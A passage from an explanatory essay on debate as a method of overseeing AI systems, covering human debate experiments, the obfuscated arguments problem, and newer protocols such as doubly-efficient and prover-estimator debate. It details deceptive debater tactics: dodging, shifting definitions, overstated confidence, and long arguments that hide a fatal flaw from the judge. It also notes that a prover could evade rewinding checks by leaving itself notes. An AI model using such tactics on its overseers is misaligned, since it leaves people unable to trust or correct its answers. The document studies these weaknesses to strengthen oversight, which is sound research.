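They start from the formal models in which a program puts small questions to a human. They assume that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of these questions, where the questions x come from some probability distribution μ. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob argues that it is false, and Bob gets an extra power:

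1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions as unreliable, so R(x) = 1 if it marks question x and 0 otherwise.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions. In symbols, the probability that R(x) = 1 when x comes from μ must be at most ε.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, at equilibrium Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of the questions. Bob can mark the questions that the human gets wrong and correct the answers, so Alice can't win with a false statement that depends on those mistakes.

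The judge who thinks that 9 is prime counts seven primes up to 16. If ε is one sixteenth and all 16 numbers are equally likely, Bob may change one of the judge's answers. If Alice claims at least seven primes, Bob changes the answer for 9 and she loses, as she should. If she claims at least four, she wins, because Bob can only reduce the count to six. But if she claims exactly six, which is true, Bob leaves the judge's answers alone and she loses, so a loss for Alice doesn't show that her statement is false.

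True statements about narrow subjects are especially likely to lose. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob may change 1,000 answers. If the truth of Alice's statement depends on only 300 of them, and Bob chooses his rule after hearing the statement, he can change all 300, and Alice can't win even if her statement is true.

The choice of the distribution μ matters too. It could describe the questions that people normally answer, or the questions that trained debaters ask them. A human might be wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could keep asking strange questions that nearly all fall within that 0.1%. The developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary ones. Either choice requires assuming that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions.

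Bob's rule is also far too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Hilton and Irving suggest replacing it with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever a question comes up, the system asks Cliff whether to mark it, then resets him so that earlier questions can't influence his answers. The system can check that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions by testing him on a sample from μ. But Cliff has to decide what to mark without following the debate, so he may need to have thought through a great deal in advance. Hilton and Irving don't yet know how to avoid this. If the debaters have limited computing power, the guarantee covers only sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

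Someone also has to choose ε, which is difficult when no one has the correct answers to compare with the human's. If developers know μ, they could give a sample of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. The teams' disagreements with the original judges would give some idea of ε, but the two groups may share biases. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on a task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. This shows how many mistakes the method can allow for while remaining useful, but the judges may make more.

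## Can a false argument be too complex to refute?

Even a judge without the biases and mistakes that misled the judges in the previous section can pick the wrong side if the honest debater can't find the flaw in a false argument. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem while testing debate on people.

### Experts arguing about physics

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe tests from the second half of 2019 in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers, and training an AI on a layperson's ratings creates the same incentive. Rules that make the physicist honest might therefore work for the AI too.

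In each debate, one expert defended the right answer and was honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate. The team aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, because it wanted honesty to have a large and obvious advantage.

Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. Such questions confuse laypeople but need little mathematics, and someone who understands the physics can explain the answer. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but no one on the team could explain why.

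At first the debaters wrote free text, and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, because dishonest debaters could keep the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. In one debate, when the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density, the dishonest one pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down misleadingly, so that each claim was true but together the claims led to the wrong answer.

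The team responded with a recursive debate, which splits a claim into subclaims and continues with one disputed subclaim until the judge can check it. In each round, each debater makes a short argument of two to four claims and then objects to parts of the other's. Each debater concedes or contests the objections, and the next round is about one of the contested ones. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

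They kept finding new tactics and changing the rules. By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on further tests, the main changes were these:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Debaters state explicit claims, and the debate continues with one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that mislead together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
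| Exploiting doubt about what counts as "true" | The judge decides which answer is better |
| Changing what a word means | Debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of each other |
| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Overstating confidence | Debaters give probabilities, and a scoring rule punishes confident errors |

The change from "true" to "better" deals with claims such as "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so the debaters could argue forever about whether the claim is false or meaningless. Under the new rule, the honest debater can answer that France has no king, and the judge only has to decide whether that is a better answer than "yes".

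Debate needs the scoring rule because a simple win or loss rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score penalizes the rare loss heavily, so the average penalty is about 0.10 for the honest debater and 0.18 for the dishonest one.

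### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10. She says three of them are no greater than 5, and two are between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong because only 7 is left. When Bob challenges the second count, Alice says she meant to include 5, but when he challenges the addition, she says she meant to exclude it.

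A debater can ask which meaning of an ambiguous term her opponent intended, but this is harder when the concepts are unfamiliar and each argument is limited to 250 characters. In one physics debate, the dishonest side said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but no water has to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters could sometimes explain this to the judge, but not reliably. The judge couldn't just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters were also ambiguous.

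The remedy was to let Bob cross-examine a copy of Alice saved when she made the statement. (In the cross-examination described earlier, one debater instead writes out a whole computation and the other points to a mistake.) The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob later challenged, so it can't tailor its answer to the challenge. If it says the iceberg is only the ice, Bob attacks the claim that water spills, and if it includes the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. Bob can also question several copies and show the judge any contradiction between their answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater quotes.

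You can save a copy of an AI debater but not of a human one, so debates between people needed a substitute. One was to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. Another was to have a teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the original statement, answer in the debater's place.

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate solve harder problems. Theorem 1 shows that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, but its halving method needs snapshots of a program's memory that are short enough to write down. If the memory is too large, Alice can give only a vague summary of each snapshot and fill in the details later to suit herself. With cross-examination, Bob can ask her copies for any single bit of memory at any step. If their answers are consistent, they amount to a complete record of the computation that nobody has to write out. Bob can then steer the debate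 to a wrong step in that record. This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long.

Bob has to know how Alice's copies would answer and find one wrong step among exponentially many. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result, like Theorem 1, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, because each debater wants to be unpredictable to the opponent while agreeing with its own copies. That would be a problem for an argument about what happens at equilibrium.

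### A flaw that neither debater can find

Cross-examination can make Alice commit to an argument, but Bob still has to find the mistake in it. This problem first appeared in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther, in which Elizabeth Barnes played both sides. She believed that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

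The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall. But debate is supposed to let the judge settle one small claim instead of weighing two large arguments, and Barnes had no small claim to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a fatal error. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Each step may be clearly written, but the argument is so long that checking a few steps at random will probably miss the error.

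Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, and each looks 99% likely to be sound. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument is more likely than not to contain an error, although no single step looks wrong. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. But knowing this raises the chance that any particular step is wrong from 1% to only about 1.6% (0.01 divided by 0.63). If he challenges a step at random, he loses about 98% of the time.

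Alice doesn't need to know where the error is to make an argument like this. Barnes and Christiano show how to do it in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Bob has to guess which one to attack. Alice then splits each claim again, using a similar trick that adds no new errors. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it by guessing.

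In the looser version for ordinary language, Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it's wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then does the same for the next subclaim. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

### Proving that a number is prime

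Cryptography provides a cleaner example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime.

Bob can show that she is wrong without finding a factor. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime. This calculation doesn't produce the factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this check, but a stronger version, the Miller–Rabin test, works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits.

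Alice responds by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob's test shows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he picks one, she splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each half. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debaters could reach a single number in about a thousand halvings. If Bob could always pick a half that contains a factor, he would end up with a factor of RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to find quickly. If he guesses, he almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor. The judge then confirms by division that Alice is right about that number and gives her the win.

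Alice only had to name some ranges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example with more than two ranges at a time, and Bob's task is just as hard.

Prime counting can fail in this way too. Earlier, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was false. Suppose instead that both debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and must estimate larger ones. They know the true total for one large range, and Alice claims eight more. She spreads the extra eight evenly over the halves, and Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half has more of them. After ten halvings, the remaining range contains on average less than a hundredth of an extra prime, so her count for it is probably exactly right.

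Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. Bob could explain that the proof behind his test is much easier to check than Alice's claims about factors, so failing to find a mistake in his proof is stronger evidence than failing to find one in her argument. A judge could learn to reject arguments like hers. Barnes and Christiano's physics examples are harder to deal with because the honest and dishonest arguments look much the same.

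### Why simple fixes fail

A judge who distrusts every long argument, because a conclusion that depends on a hundred steps may well be false even if each step is 99% likely, will also distrust honest arguments that are long. When Barnes and Christiano drew honest arguments about their physics questions as trees of subclaims, they had about 30 claims in a tree before it was half complete. In the largest disagreement over a final claim, one side was almost 100% sure and the other was 96% sure. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

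The judge could require Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument or lose, but finding it may take far more computation than Alice used to make the argument. If the judge instead rules against Alice whenever Bob says there is an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any sound argument by claiming it has one.

Random checks work if the argument is short or if it would take many errors to make the conclusion false. They don't help much when one claim among 1,024 is false, because the judge would have to check about 920 claims for a 90% chance of finding it.

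Another option is to have both debaters write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate human judgement check every step. This removes the need for a clever debate, but also the advantage of recursion. With three levels of splitting and 100 subclaims at each, a debate can represent an argument of a million steps while the debaters write out only 300 claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a debater who can't tell which branch is false has to check all of them.

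Alice's argument isn't how she actually reached her belief, but that may not be a reason to suspect her more than Bob. He may have relied on intuitions and shortcuts that he can't justify to a layperson, so his argument may not match his reasoning either.

Bob could also argue that Alice's approach tends to hide errors. For example, an experienced physicist might feel that one way of setting up a problem makes it needlessly messy. If that feeling comes from having solved hundreds of problems, there may be no short argument for it, and the judge can't tell it from an excuse. According to Barnes and Christiano, debate runs into this difficulty only if Bob also can't convince the judge that Alice could be expected to point out any flaw in Bob's own argument.

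A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests giving one debater more computing power and seeing whether the result changes. This may expose milder cases, where a bit more work would uncover a better answer. It won't help with factoring a large number like RSA-2048, where extra work achieves nothing until someone finds a factor.

### The central claim with limited debaters

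Irving and colleagues' central claim was that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. With an obfuscated argument, lying and recognizing the lie can both take little computation, while showing the judge the false step takes far too much. The claim is therefore false for arguments of this kind when debaters have limited computing power, though it may still be true for others.

This is worse than the earlier example of the single black swan because Bob loses even though he knows Alice is wrong. In that example, he couldn't find the swan and so might not have known. A judge with unlimited time would check every step and find the error, so the debate fails to reach the idealized verdict even if the actual judge is unbiased and the question has a clear answer.

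Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob would factor RSA-2048 and pick the right range every time. The theorem is still true, but it describes optimal play, which real debaters can't always find.

Barnes and Christiano hadn't expected debaters to have unlimited computation in practice. They had hoped that an AI's own concepts would let it work through arguments that are exponentially long when written in human terms, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, they argue, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is roughly NP with a randomized checker: one side supplies a proof of polynomial length, and a checker who may flip coins verifies it in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists think MA is far smaller than PSPACE.

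### How serious is the problem?

Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the general worry years earlier. They found that dishonest people can often create such arguments in ordinary language. They believed they could do so for every physics question they were studying, and they published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In these examples, the early splits did not show which half of the argument contained the mistake.

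This shows that obfuscated arguments aren't limited to cryptography, but not how often they would win. The researchers built the examples themselves and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear that the tactic helped in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters had many other tactics there. However, AI systems may be better at obfuscation than people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on obfuscation, note that the tactic emerged naturally in the human debates and take this as a sign that debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings.

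Barnes and Christiano wrote that the problem may be "an important quantitative limitation" on debate and on amplification, the method debate grew out of. Debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either short enough or still correct despite a few errors. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

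They saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably identify, which some later protocols attempt. The other was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data without making it justify each answer in a debate.

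## Can new debate rules stop obfuscated arguments?

Alice's defence of RSA-2048 worked because she could make claims that nobody could check, and because it was Bob's job to find the false one. Two newer sets of rules each change one of these conditions. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step in a form Bob can check, while prover-estimator debate moves the job of finding the mistake from Bob to Alice.

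### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a program M, which may be a list of instructions in ordinary language, such as the plan for reviewing research on caffeine. It runs for T steps, and some of the steps put a small question to the human oracle. In the simplest case, the human always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that M ends with "yes", and Bob disputes this:

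1. Alice writes out what happens at every step, including the answer she expects the human to give to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking the human at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of the steps she wrote out is wrong, as with the gates in the earlier circuit. Bob finds the wrong step by running M himself and comparing the results. If her answer is true and she wrote out the run correctly, every step passes the check.

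For a program that runs for T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, so a million-step program takes roughly 20 times as much work to debate as to run. The number of questions to the human doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, whereas in Theorem 1 both had unlimited power. For problems of this kind, this result proves Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

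Alice can't use her RSA-2048 trick here. If M tests every possible factor, its run is far too long to write out. If M is the Miller–Rabin test, Bob can run the same test and find her false step.

Alice may also propose a solution for M to check. For example, she could write her own plan for studying caffeine and justify each part, and M would be "check every part of the plan, then carry it out". The guarantee covers only the work after she has found the plan, and finding it may have been much harder.

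The debaters can't consult a person at every step, so they predict what a person would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't assume the debaters report these predictions honestly. Only the judge asks real people, so only its questions take up human time. After training, Bob keeps checking Alice's work without human help, and the user trusts her answer unless Bob objects.

### Steps with random results

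Real people don't always agree with each other, or with what they said last week. In the 2018 game, Alice could choose the noise in a simulation to suit herself. Doubly-efficient debate takes that choice away from her. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the result is "yes".
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The two numbers are added, and only the part after the decimal point counts. If it is no greater than Alice's probability, the result is "yes".
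4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her number.

If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

Suppose that in the caffeine review, Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The copies pick 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. Since 0.43 is less than 0.75, the transcript records a flaw, and the review leaves the study out. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other picks. Alice can still lie about the probabilities, but the judge can check those with a survey.

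Small errors in the probabilities may add up, though. Suppose M outputs yes on a contract only if a person approves each of its 1,000 clauses, and every clause is certain to pass. If each clause's chance of approval fell by 0.1 percentage points, the probability that M outputs yes would fall from 100% to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M outputs yes changes by less than Kδ. K is about 1 for a program that outputs the answer to a single question, but over 600 for the contract.

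| Human's answers | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, judge reads the whole debate | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed, judge reads selected parts | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Random, judge reads selected parts | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The table leaves out constant factors. S is the amount of memory the program uses, and l is the length of a question to the human. The first row uses the halving method from the proof of Theorem 1. In the last row, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time if M itself would be right more than two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises the honest side's chance of winning.

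The method saves human time only if K is well below the square root of T. In the contract example, K² is over 360,000, so reading all 1,000 clauses would take less human time. This limitation matters because contracts are among the examples that motivated the work, and a misplaced comma in one can cost millions. One remedy is to design M to use the majority answer from many people for each clause, which makes M less sensitive. This takes little extra human time because the debaters predict most of the answers.

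A constant number of questions can still be very large. With K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1 in 600 in Alice's probability, and the published protocol does this by collecting about 20 million answers to one question. Proofs often use larger constants than they need, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified by computer uses different ones. But even an ordinary survey with a margin of error of 1 in 600 needs around 350,000 answers. In practice, the judge would have to accept a much larger error or ask a model trained to imitate people.

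### Arguments that are too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate covers only conclusions that a person could have verified by reading the full argument, and an AI's reasoning may be impractically long once it is broken into steps small enough for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the case where this expanded version is about as long as all the text the model was trained on. Even for shorter arguments, the requirement is demanding, like asking a programmer to explain every line of code in advance in case a reviewer asks about one.

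Recursion does not stop obfuscated arguments. Under this rule, Alice writes out only her own steps and then explains the one that Bob disputes, but Bob still has to know which step to dispute.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test Alice on similar problems whose answers he knows because he built them. In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask Alice which range contains a factor. If she can't tell, she probably has no grounds for her claims about RSA-2048 either. The idea works only for some kinds of problems.

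### Giving odds instead of finding the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to say which one is false, and Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, this now counts against her.

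The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the original claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains or loses points depending on whether she named the right direction.
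4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
5. After d rounds of splitting, Alice says in which direction Bob's last probability is wrong, and the judge checks the subclaim.

The payoffs depend on a number ρ (rho), which is at least 1 and describes how delicate Alice's argument may be. Alice's average payoff has three parts:

- For the opening answer, she gets 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
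- For each split, she gets (1/ρ^k) × s × (P − p). Here k counts down from d to 1, p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and P is the probability his new estimates imply. The sign s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".
- For the final check, she gets s × (j − p), where j is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds count for more, so if Bob is caught in a lie, he loses more than he gained by it earlier.

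Suppose a company has three factories, and the judge can check the accounts of only one. Let ρ be 2 and d be 1, so the three parts have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice knows that all three factories made a profit, and she says that at least two did. The first three rows of the table show what happens if Bob is honest, if he lies and then tells the truth, and if he keeps lying.

| Alice's claim | Bob's estimates | Opening | Split | Final check | Alice's average total |
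|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two made a profit (true) | 100%, then 100% for each factory | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| At least two made a profit (true) | 20%, then 100% for each factory | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| At least two made a profit (true) | 20%, then 30% for each factory, independently | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.70 | 0.758 |
| All three made a profit (false) | 0%, then 67% for each factory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

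Bob loses least by being honest. In the second row, his estimates for the factories contradict his opening estimate. In the third row, his factory estimates imply a 21.6% chance that at least two made a profit. This nearly matches his opening estimate, but the judge's check exposes him.

The last row shows an obfuscated argument. The company's overall accounts show that exactly one factory made a loss, but not which, and Alice claims that all three made a profit. Bob says there is no chance of this. He then says that each factory is equally likely to be the one that made the loss, so each has a two-thirds chance of having made a profit. Alice picks a factory and says his estimate is too low. She gains 1/3 if that factory made a profit, which happens two times out of three, and loses 2/3 if it made the loss, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to guess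 which factory made the loss, and would have lost the debate two times out of three.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two general results about this game. If Alice is honest and her argument meets certain conditions, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she gets right. So over many questions, she earns less by lying than by answering correctly.

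The equilibrium differs slightly from the one in the 2018 game. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. If the conditions hold for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them at any exact or approximate equilibrium of this kind.

Bob doesn't need to know the true answers, only to give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. Similarly, a weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" can't say on which days it will rain, but you can beat the forecast only if you can pick out days when 70% is too high or too low. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely and corrects him each time Alice finds a pattern in his errors. After a limited number of corrections, she can't find any more patterns.

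The proof has two limitations. First, it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find him, because each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. Second, the bound on Bob's size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so either Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims, or we have to hope that Bob can be much smaller than the bound.

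### Why an honest argument has to be stable

The main condition on Alice's argument is stability, which means that if each subclaim is unlikely to be wrong, the conclusion must also be fairly unlikely to be wrong.

Let z be the true answers to the subclaims, and let C be the rule that combines them into a conclusion. Let z′ be a random set of answers, some of which may be wrong. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0:

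P[C(z′) ≠ C(z)] ≤ ρε whenever P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i.

The errors may be correlated in any way, and every split that might come up in Alice's argument must meet the condition. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance of each answer given the others), which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now coauthors.

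Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If 60 of 90 studies support it, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to destroy the majority. If a random 15 of them are wrong, each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 46 of the 90 support the drug, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 46. When a conclusion needs every one of 100 subclaims, ρ is 100.

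An honest Alice needs stability. Suppose the company has 100 factories, all profitable, and Alice says so. Bob puts the probability of that at 0%. He claims that exactly one factory, equally likely to be any of them, made a loss, so each has a 99% chance of having made a profit. His estimates are consistent with each other. Alice can pick any factory and say that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01, instead of the 0.25 that the theorem would guarantee with ρ = 2. If one factory really had made a loss and nobody knew which, she would average 0. These payoffs are almost impossible to tell apart, so the protocol rejects Alice's claim in both cases. Setting ρ to 100 would let it accept the true claim, but the guaranteed payoff would fall to 1 in 10,000, and training would need a huge number of debates to detect it.

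Bob can defeat a false claim without stability, because he only needs to give estimates that Alice can't improve on. If developers wrongly assume that arguments are stable, they lose some true answers but don't accept more false ones. This is a good way to fail if enough true answers remain for the system to be useful.

### How many real arguments are stable?

Arguments that accumulate evidence are often stable, even if the pieces of evidence share an assumption. Suppose the ten papers arguing that an AI isn't scheming establish their conclusion if their common theory is correct and more than five of them are sound. Suppose also that the theory is correct and all ten papers are sound. The theory adds 1 to ρ and the papers add 2, so ρ is only 3. A single weak point isn't a serious problem, because Bob has to put all his doubt on it and Alice can pick that subclaim. The problem arises when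 there are many weak points and Bob can spread his doubt thinly over all of them.

Many important arguments fail if any one step is wrong. A mathematical proof is like this, and so is an argument that a computer system is secure, because one line of code can make the system insecure. Repeatedly splitting such an argument into halves doesn't solve the problem. A claim that needs both halves has a ρ of only 2, but an argument with 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of halving, and the honest payoff then falls to 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. Alice is no better off than if they had kept the old rules and Bob had picked halves at random.

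The method helps only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims in each split and five rounds, Bob would need about 100,000 debates to catch one flaw if he picked at random under the old rules. With ρ = 2, about 32 debates are enough for a useful training signal, ignoring constant factors.

Alice can sometimes make a delicate argument sturdier. If she is arguing that a piece of software works, for example, she can supply many tests so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. The tests are reasonable evidence that the software usually works, but much weaker evidence that nobody can break it, because an attacker needs only one input that the tests didn't cover.

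Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most arguments can be separated into precise parts and uncertain ones. A computer could check formal proofs of the precise parts, and prover-estimator debate would handle the rest. Barnes and Christiano's physics explanations, which are delicate but written in ordinary language, may not fit either category.

An honest Alice must also know whether each subclaim that could come up is true. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an experienced doctor who is right about a diagnosis but can't say which of the findings justify it.

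The paper reports no experiments, but for people who want to run some, it recommends giving the debaters different roles, asking for explicit probabilities, and training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained, so that he stays close to his best reply. Experiments could show whether ordinary training finds a good enough Bob, which the proof leaves open, and how large ρ is for arguments that language models make.

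### Is one debater enough?

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob's job is to find Alice's wrong step. *How to Avoid Debate* replaces him with random checks. This works if the program is robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human's answers change. If ε is 10%, Alice has to misreport more than 10% of the answers to reach a false conclusion, so a judge who checks 22 at random has a 90% chance of catching her. The judge also has to make sure Alice settles on her answers before she knows which ones the judge will check. Much of the paper is about how to do this when later questions depend on earlier answers.

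Random checks can't work for every program. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. For example, suppose M asks a person 1,000 questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer changes the result, so a judge without Bob, the second debater, would have to check all 1,000. If Bob points out the false answer, the judge has to check only that one. The second debater is therefore most useful for delicate arguments, which prover-estimator debate doesn't cover.

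Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the single-prover method more efficient by resetting the prover, which is possible because it is software. Alice works out a complete record of the computation but doesn't send it. The judge asks her for one piece, restores her to her state just after she finished the record, and asks for another. She can't adapt her second answer to the first question because she no longer remembers it. Cross-examination used saved copies of Alice for the same reason. The method again requires a robust program, and it fails if Alice can leave herself notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

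Guan and colleagues tested it with the kind of judge used in the 2018 digit experiment, a small network that sees only a few pixels. The largest program queried this judge 67 million times, but the verifier needed only about 76 of those answers and ran in an eighth of the time it would have taken to run the program directly. Running the program directly was faster for programs that queried the judge fewer than about seven million times. The experiment shows that the verifier can save time and judge queries when a program is robust, but it doesn't show whether the arguments people care about can be made robust.

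*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) also removes the need for Bob, by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. Alice can't forge signatures, so nobody needs to catch her misreporting an answer, and the program doesn't have to be robust. The method relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and on whoever holds the signing key. It suits a database or laboratory instrument, which can sign millions of results automatically, much better than a person, who would have to answer and sign every question in the computation. In a debate, Alice saves human time by predicting most of those answers.

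In that paper, Chiesa and colleagues mainly study whether a verifier can check an answer without seeing the confidential data behind it, such as an employee's medical records. They prove that this is impossible in general without signatures, and that adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters have the records, a dishonest one can show them to the judge. If only the honest one has them, there are still computations that no debate can verify without revealing the confidential data.

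These single-prover methods don't need an honest opponent, but Alice still has to carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge, so they can't handle arguments that are too long for doubly-efficient debate. Of these proposals, only prover-estimator debate tries to handle such arguments.

### What the proofs assume about the human

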